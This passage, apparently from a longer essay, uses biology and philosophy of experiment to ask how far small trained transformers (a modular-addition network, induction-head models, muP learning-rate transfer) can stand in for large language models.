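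Inheritance can support strong inferences between two versions of one network, but it rarely connects a small network to a large one. No other network descends from the adding network. The 410-million-parameter Pythia has more and wider layers than the 160-million-parameter one, so the two can't even share starting weights.

Distillation is the nearest thing to a family connection between networks of different sizes. Engineers train one network to imitate another's outputs, often a small one to imitate a large one. This resembles bacteria swapping genes more than it resembles descent, because traits can pass between networks with separate histories. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.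 Because of distillation, anyone comparing networks might mistake a copied trait for one that two networks had learned independently.

### Separate routes to the same solution

Unrelated animals often evolve similar traits because they face similar problems, and biologists can reason from that too. Rosa and Seibel estimated how much food the colossal squid needs and compared that amount with the needs of fast-swimming predators from other lineages. The squid needed far less, so they doubted that it chases its prey. Levy and Currie call this an inference between ecotypes, groups that share a way of life, and count it as part of the same comparative method as inference from ancestry.

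For networks without a common ancestor, convergence of this kind looks like the most promising substitute for common descent. Interpretability researchers use the term "universality" for the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and mechanisms. Convergence should produce shared traits wherever one solution is much better, or much easier to learn, than the alternatives.

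In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the hypothesis on tasks such as combining shuffles. In the five-card task, the network is given two rearrangements and has to identify which of the 120 possible rearrangements has the same effect as doing one after the other. Addition modulo 113 is a task of the same general type. They trained networks of two designs on seven such tasks with four seeds each, and one of the designs on the five-card task with 50 seeds.

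Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all the networks used the same method, representing each rearrangement as a table of numbers, multiplying the tables, and reading off the answer. But several sets of tables work, and the networks differed in which ones they learned. The simplest set has a single number for each rearrangement, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Networks most often learned that set and a set of four-by-four tables. Some learned others, and none of the 50 learned the six-by-six set. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, the view that networks share general principles, and against strong universality, the view that they share the details as well.

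Other researchers dispute even the shared method. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks trained on the five- and six-card tasks and described a different algorithm, which breaks the problem down using smaller families of rearrangements. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) suggests that their account may also be incomplete. It notes that the account guarantees perfect accuracy only with extra assumptions, and that Stander and colleagues did not explicitly investigate how far their networks met those assumptions. Since two teams can study the same kind of network and report different algorithms, an apparent difference between networks may only reflect how researchers described them.

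Something like that seems to have happened with modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and reported two algorithms. In the Clock, the network adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. In the Pizza, it averages two points on a circle and works from the midpoint. Which one a network learned depended on its width and on a setting that controlled how much its attention could vary. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did.

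Two later studies have largely removed the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Neurons of a given frequency narrow the answer to a range of candidates, and the network combines several frequencies to select the right one. They found this pattern in networks with and without attention. The number of frequencies grew only logarithmically with the modulus, as their theory predicted.

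In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had made public. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at the signals going into each group. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the same filled disc. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, part of the standard account of the adding network needs revising, though not the circles themselves. Design still makes some difference, because a network that received its two numbers side by side, with no attention layer, produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Their proof assumes that neurons respond in simple waves, so it may not cover the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found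 no circles.

Whether separately trained networks learn the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare this to two programmers implementing the same standard search procedure, one with a queue and the other with a linked list. Networks trained to add combine several frequencies, and a new one will probably do so too, but probably not with the same frequencies.

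In the invented example about ancestry, much depended on how easily a trait evolves separately. Biologists can't rerun evolution to find out, but anyone with a modest computer can train 50 small networks from different seeds and count how many develop a given trait.

But the count applies only to networks trained on the same problem. A biologist can infer that two relatives share a trait without knowing what the trait is for, but predicting that two networks will converge requires knowing what each was trained to do and whether other solutions would work as well. An adding network is trained only to add, whereas sums appear only occasionally in a language model's training text, and the model uses many of the same weights to process the rest of that text. A two-layer language model is a better guide to Mistral Large 4 in this respect because it is also trained to predict text, though its small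 size allows far fewer ways of doing so.

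## Whether the same material matters

A fly and a mouse are made of much the same material. Some philosophers think that shared material alone makes an experiment on one thing a better guide to another than a calculation could be. If they are right, a small transformer might be a better guide to Mistral Large 4 than an equation is, even though the two networks have no common ancestor and learned different tasks. These philosophers were comparing laboratory experiments with computer simulations. Trained networks are an awkward case for that comparison because they run on computers, as simulations do, but need not simulate anything.

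### People in a classroom and bacteria in flasks

In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin ran a market in a classroom. He gave each buyer a card showing the most they could pay, and each seller a card showing the least they could accept. The prices came from an ordinary model of supply and demand, which predicted how many sales there would be and at what price. The participants then bargained with each other and made more sales than the model predicted, at a lower average price. Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium.

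Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, uses this case to argue that experiments are a more powerful way to learn about the world than mathematical models. Chamberlin's rules were artificial, but real people made decisions under them, whereas a model of a market contains only mathematics. She thinks we are more justified in drawing conclusions from the classroom experiment because "the world and experiment share the same stuff".

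Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, calls this view the materiality thesis and rejects it. She also finds it in the work of Francesco Guala, who argued in 2002 that an experiment has a "deep, material" correspondence to its target while a simulation has only an "abstract, formal" one. Guala reasoned that the same material causes operate inside and outside the laboratory, so an economist who experiments on people can learn how they behave without first having a theory of how they decide.

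The thesis needs an account of what counts as the same material. Parke points out that nearly all living things are made of the same six chemical elements, so at that level almost every experiment in biology would count as using the same material as its target. She suggests a scale instead, on which a chemist's sample of uranium matches other uranium very closely, a mouse matches a human less closely, and a plastic mouse matches a real one hardly at all.

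She then shows that this scale doesn't always reflect what makes an inference good. In February 1988 Richard Lenski's group started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell and let them evolve in identical flasks. After 10,000 generations, three of the populations were mutating about a hundred times as fast as before. Some gene variants stop a cell from repairing its copying errors. Because these bacteria never mix their genes, such a variant can spread by sharing a genome with a useful mutation. Paul Sniegowski and colleagues suggested that the same might happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Their inference does depend on the laboratory bacteria closely resembling the wild ones.

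The cells in Lenski's flasks grew larger in steps. In one population, their average size stayed the same for 300 generations, rose by more than 25 per cent over the next 100, and then stayed the same for another 300. Lenski's group proposed that useful mutations sweeping through a population might also explain sudden changes in the fossil record, provided that the environment was constant and useful mutations were rare. Both conditions could hold whatever the ancient organisms were made of, so the explanation could apply even to clams.

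Parke concludes that we can't judge how much we can infer from a study by whether it is called an experiment. She accepts that a physical sample is often the best place to start when we know little. For a new combination of drugs, she would trust a test on mice over a computer simulation of the human body. But chemists know enough about bonds to calculate how swapping one atom for another in DNA would change the angles between them, and she thinks that making the swap in the laboratory would cost much more without giving them better knowledge of the result.

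Biologists can also experiment on living material without relying on a process it shares with the target. Weber (2014), in *Experimental Modeling in Biology*, contrasts two experiments on *E. coli*. In 1959 Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Jacques Monod showed that the bacterium switches on a group of genes when a repressor protein detaches from its DNA. They meant the result to apply to other copies of the same genes and protein, so the process in the laboratory was physically the same as in the target. Much later, other biologists engineered two strains of *E. coli* to behave like predator and prey. One strain killed the other with a toxin but also needed a substance that the other released. Here poisoning stands in for eating, a physically different process. Weber thinks such work has more in common with theoretical modelling than with ordinary experiments.

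His contrast also fits the two uses of the adding network, although he does not discuss networks. Researchers who use it to find out how other transformers learn to add are studying the same process in both. But when the network is used to explain sudden abilities in larger language models, extra passes through the data stand in for something different, extra parameters.

Wendy Parker argued against the materiality thesis on different grounds in 2009. A computer is a physical object that scientists set up, run and observe, so she counted a simulation study as a material experiment on the computer. In her view, an inference to the target depends on whether the two systems are similar in the respects that matter to the question, and material is only sometimes one of those respects. Weather forecasters, for example, use computers, even though a tank of real air and water is much closer in material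 to the atmosphere.

Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, agrees with Parker that an experimenter has to intervene on a system and observe that same system, but he denies that people who run simulations do this to their computers. Suppose a scientist sends a simulation of colliding galaxies to a network of machines, which assigns it to one of them at random. She gets her results without learning which machine ran it, so it is odd to say that she observed that machine. She didn't intervene on any galaxies either. Beisbart concludes that a simulation is not an experiment, though it can model a possible experiment.

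In a later paper, Parker asks whether simulations can provide evidence for hypotheses about the real world, and notes that people have conflicting intuitions about this.

### What a network is made of

For most laboratory objects it is fairly clear what the material is. A network has several candidates.

In the most literal sense, a network's material is its hardware. The adding network and Mistral Large 4 both run on silicon chips, but so do spreadsheets and galaxy simulations. The shared chips are therefore a poor reason to generalise from one network to the other, just as shared carbon is a poor reason to generalise from mice to humans. Moving a network to another make of chip also leaves its computation almost unchanged. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2009), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, argue that even a simulation's power to represent and predict doesn't come from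 its physical nature.

Beisbart makes a similar point by imagining a mathematical genius who can carry out any algorithm within milliseconds and makes the same sorts of errors as a computer. Scientists could use her results exactly as they use a simulation's. If she worked through the adding network's parameters, she would get the network's answers using the same circles, without any chips. Hardware can still fail, as Parker stressed. Beisbart replies that this is a reason to check the computer like any other instrument, and that checking it doesn't make it the object of study.

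The program, the sequence of operations that makes a network a transformer, is a better candidate for the shared material. The adding network and GPT-2 small share it, and it limits what both can compute. But a transformer with random weights shares it too, so we can infer little from it about what a network learns.

The remaining candidate for the shared material is the learned computation. But researchers are usually trying to find out whether two networks share that computation, so they can't use it as a reason to expect the networks to be alike.

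Guala's own idea, however, was about material causes that operate in both the laboratory and the world. The best counterpart here is gradient descent, which acts on every weight in both networks. But the same cause can have very different effects, and gradient descent trained one network on sums and the other on text. Rubber can likewise be made into a ball or a tyre, and rolling the ball is a poor way to find out how the tyre grips a wet road.

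### A storm and a transformer on a laptop

A small transformer running on a computer is a real transformer, because a transformer only has to perform certain operations on numbers in a certain order, and a computer can do that. In the same way, a program that imitates a pocket calculator really does add. A simulated storm is not a real storm, because a storm has to contain moving air and water, and the computer only calculates the wind and rain.

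The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. The model usually represents some real system, so a forecaster can ask how far the simulated wind is from the real wind. The adding network is itself a transformer, and its weights are not estimates of another transformer's weights, so there is no such gap to measure. If it gave any answer other than 24 to 57 + 80 modulo 113, that would mean it adds badly, not that it misrepresents a transformer that adds well.

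The encyclopedia also defines a simulation more broadly, as any system that people hope behaves enough like another that they can study it to learn about the other. By this definition, a small transformer studied to learn about Mistral Large 4 would be a simulation of it as well as a transformer, and a fly could be a simulation of a mouse. Something can be an instance of one thing and a simulation of another. For example, a transformer trained to forecast storms is an instance of a transformer and a simulation of the weather.

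Even a scale model made of the right material can need correcting against measurements of the real thing. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to study proposed engineering schemes. The model used real water, but a thin sheet of water doesn't flow as a bay does. The engineers therefore made the model ten times too deep for its width, then added copper strips to slow the water until the tides matched measurements from the bay.

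A small network can disprove a claim about all networks without being compared with others, because it is itself a network. For example, the adding network is a transformer that works out sums missing from its training data, so it disproves the claim that no transformer can do this. A simulated storm can't disprove a claim about storms in this way, because the simulation might be wrong.

Beisbart explains this limit on simulations with an experiment from the 1880s. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, a substance that physicists then thought carried light, and found no sign of that motion. To simulate their experiment, a programmer would have to decide whether the Earth moves relative to the ether, and the result would follow from that decision. Beisbart calls this over-control. The assumptions needed to run a simulation already imply its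 result, so the result cannot show that those assumptions are false.

A training run seems to fail the same test, because the code, the data and the starting weights together determine the finished network, apart from small rounding differences on processors that add numbers in an order that varies between runs. But Beisbart was writing about simulations of some other system. The programmer who simulates Michelson and Morley's experiment has to assume something about the Earth, whereas Nanda and colleagues didn't have to assume how a transformer would represent numbers. They ran the training procedure to find out what it produces, much as one finds the thousandth digit of π by calculating it. A critic could reply that this makes training a small network a calculation instead of an experiment, which may be right, but the result is still a fact about a transformer.

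### Causes that nobody has identified

According to a more recent defence of experiments, they have an advantage over simulations when something important is unknown, even if the material itself doesn't matter. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles, which are heavy and positively charged, at thin metal foil and found that a few bounced back. Physicists did not yet know how positive charge is arranged inside an atom, but Geiger and Marsden could still use gold, because its atoms already had the real arrangement. Anyone simulating the experiment then would have had to choose an arrangement, and that choice would have determined how the simulated particles behaved.

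According to this defence, the foil was a good guide to other gold because gold atoms also share properties that nobody has discovered yet. Some manufactured things are alike in this way too. A road test of one tyre is a good guide to others of the same model, even for a driver who doesn't know what is in the rubber, because the factory makes them all by the same process.

Training a small transformer has an advantage over describing one with equations, because the causes that shape the network operate whether or not anyone understands them. This was true of the causes that led the adding network to use circles. A theorist predicting that result without training a network would have needed assumptions about those causes. Weber reports a related view from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, that people who trust a simulation rely on principles they used to build it, while people who trust an experiment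 rely partly on knowing that its object is of the same relevant kind as the target.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can help. Suppose that a result depends on one unknown factor with $n$ equally likely settings. Someone who has to guess the setting in the large network will be right with probability $1/n$. Someone who trains a small network lets that network's own setting produce the result. Let $s$ be the probability that a common cause gives both networks the same setting, and suppose that their settings are otherwise unrelated. The probability that they match is

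$$s + \frac{1-s}{n}$$

With four settings and $s = 0.8$, this is 0.85, compared with 0.25 for the guess. If $s$ is zero, both probabilities are 0.25, and the small network is no better than a guess even though it is a real transformer. A theorist who already knows the large network's setting doesn't need the small network.

So Parker seems to be right about inferences from a small network to a particular large one. Being the same kind of thing adds no support unless the two networks are also similar in the respects that affect the result. Researchers who use an instance still need evidence that $s$ is high, but they don't have to identify all those respects beforehand, which is a considerable advantage while the theory of training is incomplete.

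### Surprise and confoundment

Morgan gives another reason for preferring experiments. A mathematical model can surprise the person who built it, but she thinks the surprise can always be traced back to what the builder put in. An experiment can also confound people, by which she means that existing theory can't explain the result. For instance, economists have found that many people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Experimenters tend to attribute such a result to a flaw in the design at first. If it persists through many repetitions and variations, they accept that it needs explaining.

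Participants can confound an experimenter only if they are free to behave unexpectedly. If Chamberlin's rules had forced everyone to trade at the predicted price, he would have learned nothing about whether markets reach it. Morgan calls too tightly constrained behaviour "over-tamed".

Parke objects to defining the difference between an experiment and a simulation by what researchers know, because the same study could then be an experiment for one person and a simulation for another. She looks for the sources of surprise in the object itself and distinguishes unexpected behaviours from hidden mechanisms. In 2007, physicists trying to make a heavy form of magnesium saw an unexpected behaviour when they also produced aluminium-42, which nobody had thought could exist. Barbara McClintock found a hidden mechanism in maize, where some genes had been moving from one place on a chromosome to another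 long before she studied them.

Parke argues that simulations can contain both. One of her examples is Avida, a program in which small pieces of self-copying code compete for computer memory. Researchers using it wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested each new mutant separately and killed any that had improved. The population went on adapting because the digital organisms had evolved to recognise the test and survived by performing worse in it.

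Parke concedes that physical systems are probably better for discovering hidden mechanisms at the lowest levels, such as the molecular level. She also denies that surprise makes a conclusion better justified. Surprise is useful when researchers are exploring, but controlled tests are largely meant to remove sources of it.

In 2018, Adrian Currie, who had earlier worked with Levy on comparing flies with equations, argued that a surprise is productive when a result conflicts with reasonable expectations about a wide range of subjects. New observations can produce such conflicts, but so can a simulation that combines things people already believed and shows what follows from them.

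### Grokking and a network set by hand

Grokking is a good test of these ideas because nobody planned it. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97. In one case the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on examples it hadn't been trained on. The researchers discovered this after leaving some runs going much longer than intended. Engineers often stop training when performance on unseen examples stops improving, and if the researchers had done so here, they would have missed the effect.

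By one of Morgan's tests, grokking is only a surprise, because people wrote the code, chose the data and set the strength of weight decay, so the network's sudden improvement must follow from what they put in. By her other test it is confounding, because existing theory did not explain why a network that had apparently finished learning should suddenly improve. The tests usually agree in economics, where human participants bring habits and ideas that no economist gave them. They give different answers for trained networks, because people can specify every ingredient of a training run and still be unable to explain the result.

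Weber notes, however, that when yeast evolves in a way evolutionary theory couldn't predict, the theory isn't necessarily wrong, because it was never meant to predict which mutations will occur. The particular frequencies in an adding network are like those mutations, since nobody expects a theory of gradient descent to predict them for a given seed. But a theory of learning ought to predict the delay, because it ought to predict when a network will do well on examples it hasn't seen.

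In Parke's terms, the delayed jump was an unexpected behaviour, and the circles that Nanda and colleagues later found were a hidden mechanism. The circles are also a problem for her concession about physical systems, because they were hidden in the individual weights, the lowest level of the network, and researchers found them by reverse-engineering software.

A network with hand-set weights is much less likely to confound anyone, though it can still surprise. Suppose an engineer writes weights that add modulo 113 using a single circle. In exact arithmetic, the network is always right. For 57 + 80, the correct answer, 24, scores 1, and its neighbours, 23 and 25, each score about 0.9985. She then runs the network in bfloat16, a compact number format common in machine learning. The closest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.9961, so 0.9985 rounds up to 1. All three answers now have the same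 score, so the scores no longer distinguish the correct one.

The engineer may well be surprised, but she can work out on paper what went wrong, because she chose both the single circle and the format that was too coarse for it. Morgan's description of mathematical models fits this network well. But it is as much a transformer as the trained network and can run on the same chips with the same operations, so neither the hardware nor the program explains why the trained network is more likely to confound people. The difference is that the trained network's engineers let gradient descent set its weights.

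Researchers can therefore over-constrain a network as easily as an economist can over-constrain a market. If Nanda and colleagues had fixed the first layer to place numbers on circles and trained only the rest, they could have learned how a network uses circles but not whether it finds them. The choice of task can also constrain what a network learns. Clock arithmetic, for example, favours circles.

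It is also unclear whether grokking happens outside experiments designed to produce it. Morgan describes the philosopher Rom Harré's distinction between laboratory versions of natural systems, such as a colony of fruit flies, and apparatus that creates things not found in nature. His everyday example of such a thing was a loaf of bread, which needs a mill and an oven. It is harder to reason from loaves to wild grasses than from laboratory flies to wild ones. Grokking in the adding network took thousands of passes through the same sums, whereas language models usually see most of their training text only a few times. Even if no language model ever groks anything, Power and colleagues' result exposed a gap in what people understood about training.

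## Three findings traced from small networks to large ones

Three attempts to apply findings from small networks to much larger ones are well documented. Engineers have copied learning rates to networks more than a hundred times the size. Interpretability researchers have searched language models for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and for the circles that the adding network uses to compute sums. The results differed, and researchers inferred some conclusions about large networks from small ones but reached others by examining the large networks directly.

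### Learning rates

Engineers must choose a network's learning rate before training starts. Training takes too long if the rate is too low, but if it is too high, each update overshoots and the loss may climb until the run is useless, a failure called divergence. Trying many rates is impractical for a network that takes months to train, so engineers have long guessed large networks' settings from small ones. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe the results of such guesses as "hit-or-miss" and explain why.

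One experiment used simple image classifiers with between 256 and 8,192 neurons in each hidden layer. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten over this range. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network performed very badly, if it trained at all. The best rate shifted similarly in transformers.

A network simple enough to work through by hand shows where the drift comes from. It passes one number $x$ to $n$ neurons and combines their outputs into one number, without the usual rule that replaces negative sums with zero. Let $U$ be the list of weights leading into the neurons and $V$ the list of weights leading out. The output is $(V \cdot U)\,x$, where $V \cdot U$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In the ordinary set-up, the entries of $U$ start with a typical size of 1 and those of $V$ with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$.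 One step of gradient descent at the rate $\eta$ changes $V$ to $V + \eta\theta U$ and $U$ to $U + \eta\theta V$, where $\theta$ depends on the training example and the error. The output is then

$$\bigl(V\cdot U \;+\; \eta\theta\, U\cdot U \;+\; \eta\theta\, V\cdot V \;+\; \eta^2\theta^2\, U\cdot V\bigr)\,x$$

$U \cdot U$ is the sum of $n$ squares of about 1 each, so it is about $n$, whereas $V \cdot V$ is only about 1. The effect of the change in $V$ on the output therefore grows with the width, and the same step moves the output of an 8,192-neuron network about 32 times as far as that of a 256-neuron one. Dividing the learning rate by $n$ prevents this growth. But the change in $U$ then moves the output by only about $\theta/n$ times $x$, so the weights leading into the neurons barely learn. Real networks have the same imbalance between layers, and the learning rate that best balances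 them depends on the width.

Yang and colleagues remove the imbalance by scaling each layer separately. In the example, they start the entries of $V$ at a typical size of $1/n$ and use the rate $\eta/n$ for $V$ and $\eta n$ for $U$. The two middle terms become

$$\frac{\eta\theta}{n}\,U\cdot U \approx \eta\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\theta n\,V\cdot V \approx \eta\theta$$

and neither depends on $n$ any more. A value of $\eta$ that suits a narrow network should therefore suit a wide one too. A biologist who reasons from mice to humans about metabolism has to correct for size, but here the engineers set up both networks so that the number needs no correction. They got the recipe from earlier mathematical work on infinitely wide networks, so an equation told them how to make a small network a good guide to a large one.

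They tested the recipe by tuning a small network, copying its settings to a larger one and training the larger one. In the table below, a higher score is better for the translator, and a lower loss is better for the language models. BERT is a Google language model that fills in missing words, and GPT-3 is a language model OpenAI released in 2020.

| Large network | Small network | With copied settings | For comparison |
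|---|---|---|---|
| Translator, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Score of 35.33 | 35.00 after tuning the large network at equal cost |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Loss of 1.683 | 1.731 with established settings |
| GPT-3 type, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Loss of 1.98 | 2.03 with GPT-3's original settings |

The translator and BERT runs diverged when settings were copied under the ordinary scaling instead. For the 6.7-billion-parameter network, searching for settings on the small network used only 7 per cent as much computing as the full training run.

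The comparison with GPT-3 is less reliable than it looks in the table. The researchers mistakenly gave the comparison network a different method of encoding word positions. They also trained their own network with more precise arithmetic, after numerical problems made its training diverge repeatedly. Either difference might account for some of the improvement. The BERT result is better evidence, though it covers a much smaller increase in size.

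Some settings didn't carry over, including weight decay and dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. The right amount of each depends on how much data there is as well as on the network's size. This matters for the adding network because its delayed jump in accuracy depends on weight decay. The mathematical argument covers only width. The evidence for transfer to deeper networks, larger batches of data and longer training comes from experiments, and transfer was reliable only when the small network was at least about 256 neurons wide and four layers deep. Yang and colleagues warn that settings may not carry over to different data or tasks, so the adding network's learning rate would be a poor choice for Mistral Large 4.

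The researchers inferred the learning rate for the 6.7-billion-parameter network from the small network, without searching for the best rate on the large one. The full training run tested whether that rate was good, not whether it was the best available. For the translator, they had enough compute to search at both sizes. With the same number of trials, searching on the large network gave slightly better results, but the difference disappeared as the number of trials grew.

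They point out that if the small network behaved exactly like the large one, there would be no reason to train the large one. The method is useful only because the best settings stop changing at a width where the network's performance is still improving. They call the best settings a "coarse" variable and the function the network computes a "fine" one, and they don't know why the coarse variable settles at a much smaller width. A learned mechanism is part of how a network computes its function, so the success with learning rates is weak evidence that mechanisms also carry over from small networks to large ones.

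### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, started from a mechanism they had fully traced in networks with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer marks each word with a trace of the word before it, and a head in the second layer, called an induction head, searches those traces for the current word. The induction head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and another list, called a key, at each earlier position. It draws most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, the best match is at "Dursley", whose key contains the trace of "Mrs", so the head copies "Dursley".

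An induction head can continue a sequence that never appeared in training, even a random one, because it doesn't store pairs of words. It can also make a network's predictions worse. Networks got worse at predicting "Potter" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* once their induction heads had formed, because the paragraph mentions Mrs Dursley twice before it first mentions Mrs Potter.

Olsson and colleagues studied how much of in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, comes from induction heads. They measured in-context learning by how much better a network predicts the 500th piece of a text than the 50th. In networks with at least two layers, this score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, during the same short period when these heads formed.

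In small networks, researchers could test whether induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning. Deleting these heads from networks without MLPs removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers also changed the design so that each position's key included part of the previous position's key, which gave a single layer information that normally takes two layers to compute. One-layer networks then showed the improvement for the first time, and deeper networks showed it earlier in training. Both results would be expected if induction heads were responsible.

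The researchers did not delete heads from their full-scale networks, the largest of which had about 13 billion parameters. Induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time in these networks, but with only 15 snapshots of each network, the timing is weaker evidence that the two are linked. The researchers also found heads in a 40-layer network that did more than copy. One head that copied random sequences also matched words between English, French and German. Another helped to sort phrases such as "April fish" and "purple pear" into categories, and placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right type.

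The researchers rated their evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only networks, but medium and correlational for large ones. They argued from small networks to large ones on the grounds that every measurement they could make looked alike at all sizes, and a change in mechanism should have shown up in at least one of them. This is circumstantial evidence of the kind that Levy and Currie describe. The researchers treated it cautiously, suggesting that when induction heads form, large networks might also learn other ways of combining heads that small networks have no room for.

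Even clearly identifying an induction head in a large network may not confirm that it uses the small network's mechanism. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random text, and they report signs that GPT-2 produces this behaviour by a different route. In that route, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current word and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. A claim that large networks have induction heads could therefore mean either that they show the same behaviour as small ones or that they use the same mechanism.

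Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, deleted heads from 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and one from Meta's Llama family. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs contain a compact code for a task. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, the code represents something like "give the opposite". Adding this code to the network's computation can make the network do the task without examples. To find function vector heads, the researchers scrambled the answers in a prompt so that the examples were useless. They replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

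Their main test gave each network ten examples of a task and one new question. Deleting function vector heads reduced accuracy much more than deleting induction heads, and the difference widened as the networks grew. Some heads scored highly on both measures, so the researchers repeated the test, deleting heads of one type but keeping any that were also top heads of the other. In networks with over a billion parameters, deleting induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as deleting heads at random. In the smallest network, deleting either type had a similar effect.

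This doesn't flatly contradict the earlier work, because the two groups measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in prediction error between the 500th and 50th pieces of text, they found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in networks with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as networks grew. Below 160 million parameters, deleting either type hurt this score no more than deleting random heads. That is in some tension with the strong effect in the even smaller networks Olsson and colleagues studied, although the strongest of those results came from networks without MLPs.

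The two types of head also seem to be linked during training. In Pythia, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but the researchers found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads may help the model develop the more useful function vector heads, but they haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming. If they are right, a small network shows an early stage of what a large one later develops, and someone who studied only the small one would mistake that stage for the final mechanism.

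Induction heads still matter for some tasks in larger networks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes networks that had to predict artificial sequences from patterns earlier in the same sequence. With all induction heads deleted, networks with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Deleting the same number of other heads at random had little effect. The researchers deleted heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the head's function. The small effect of the random deletions makes such disruption a less likely explanation for the drop in performance.

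Small networks have remained useful for explaining how the heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training can change the transformer's weights in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length should require about four times as many training steps. Researchers could test that prediction in a larger network without first tracing its whole mechanism.

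### The rotation algorithm with small numbers

The adding network's method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus than 113. Suppose that a network has to add 5 and 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. On a circle with seven positions, one step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The network doesn't store these angles directly. It stores the cosine and sine of each, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The school formulas then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

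$$\cos:\quad (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$$
$$\sin:\quad (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) \approx 0.97$$

These correspond to an angle of 102.9 degrees, two steps round the circle. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that point and the candidate's position. It can also do the same on a circle where each number sits at twice the angle ($k = 2$) and add the scores.

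| Candidate answers | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one circle, the correct answer beats its neighbours by 0.38, and with two it beats them by 1.60. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied does this with five circles and 113 candidates. (Later researchers dispute how its layers combine the two angles, but not that it uses circles.)

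Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could watch it form. They tested versions of the network from different points in training, first with only the five key frequencies and then with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network mostly memorized answers. It built the circles between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated this sort of measurement most completely. Nanda and colleagues note that their measures are specific to small networks on one task.

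The same mechanism appears in at least one other network. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a network whose task involves modular addition as one of several steps. The signals entering its second MLP layer almost perfectly match the predicted sum of two waves, one for each number. But both networks were trained to do modular addition, so this is weak evidence about networks trained on ordinary text.

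### How language models add

We might expect something similar in language models, because they have to predict the sums that appear in text, and decimal numbers also have cycles. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, and odd and even numbers alternate. Circles are a convenient way to represent anything that repeats.

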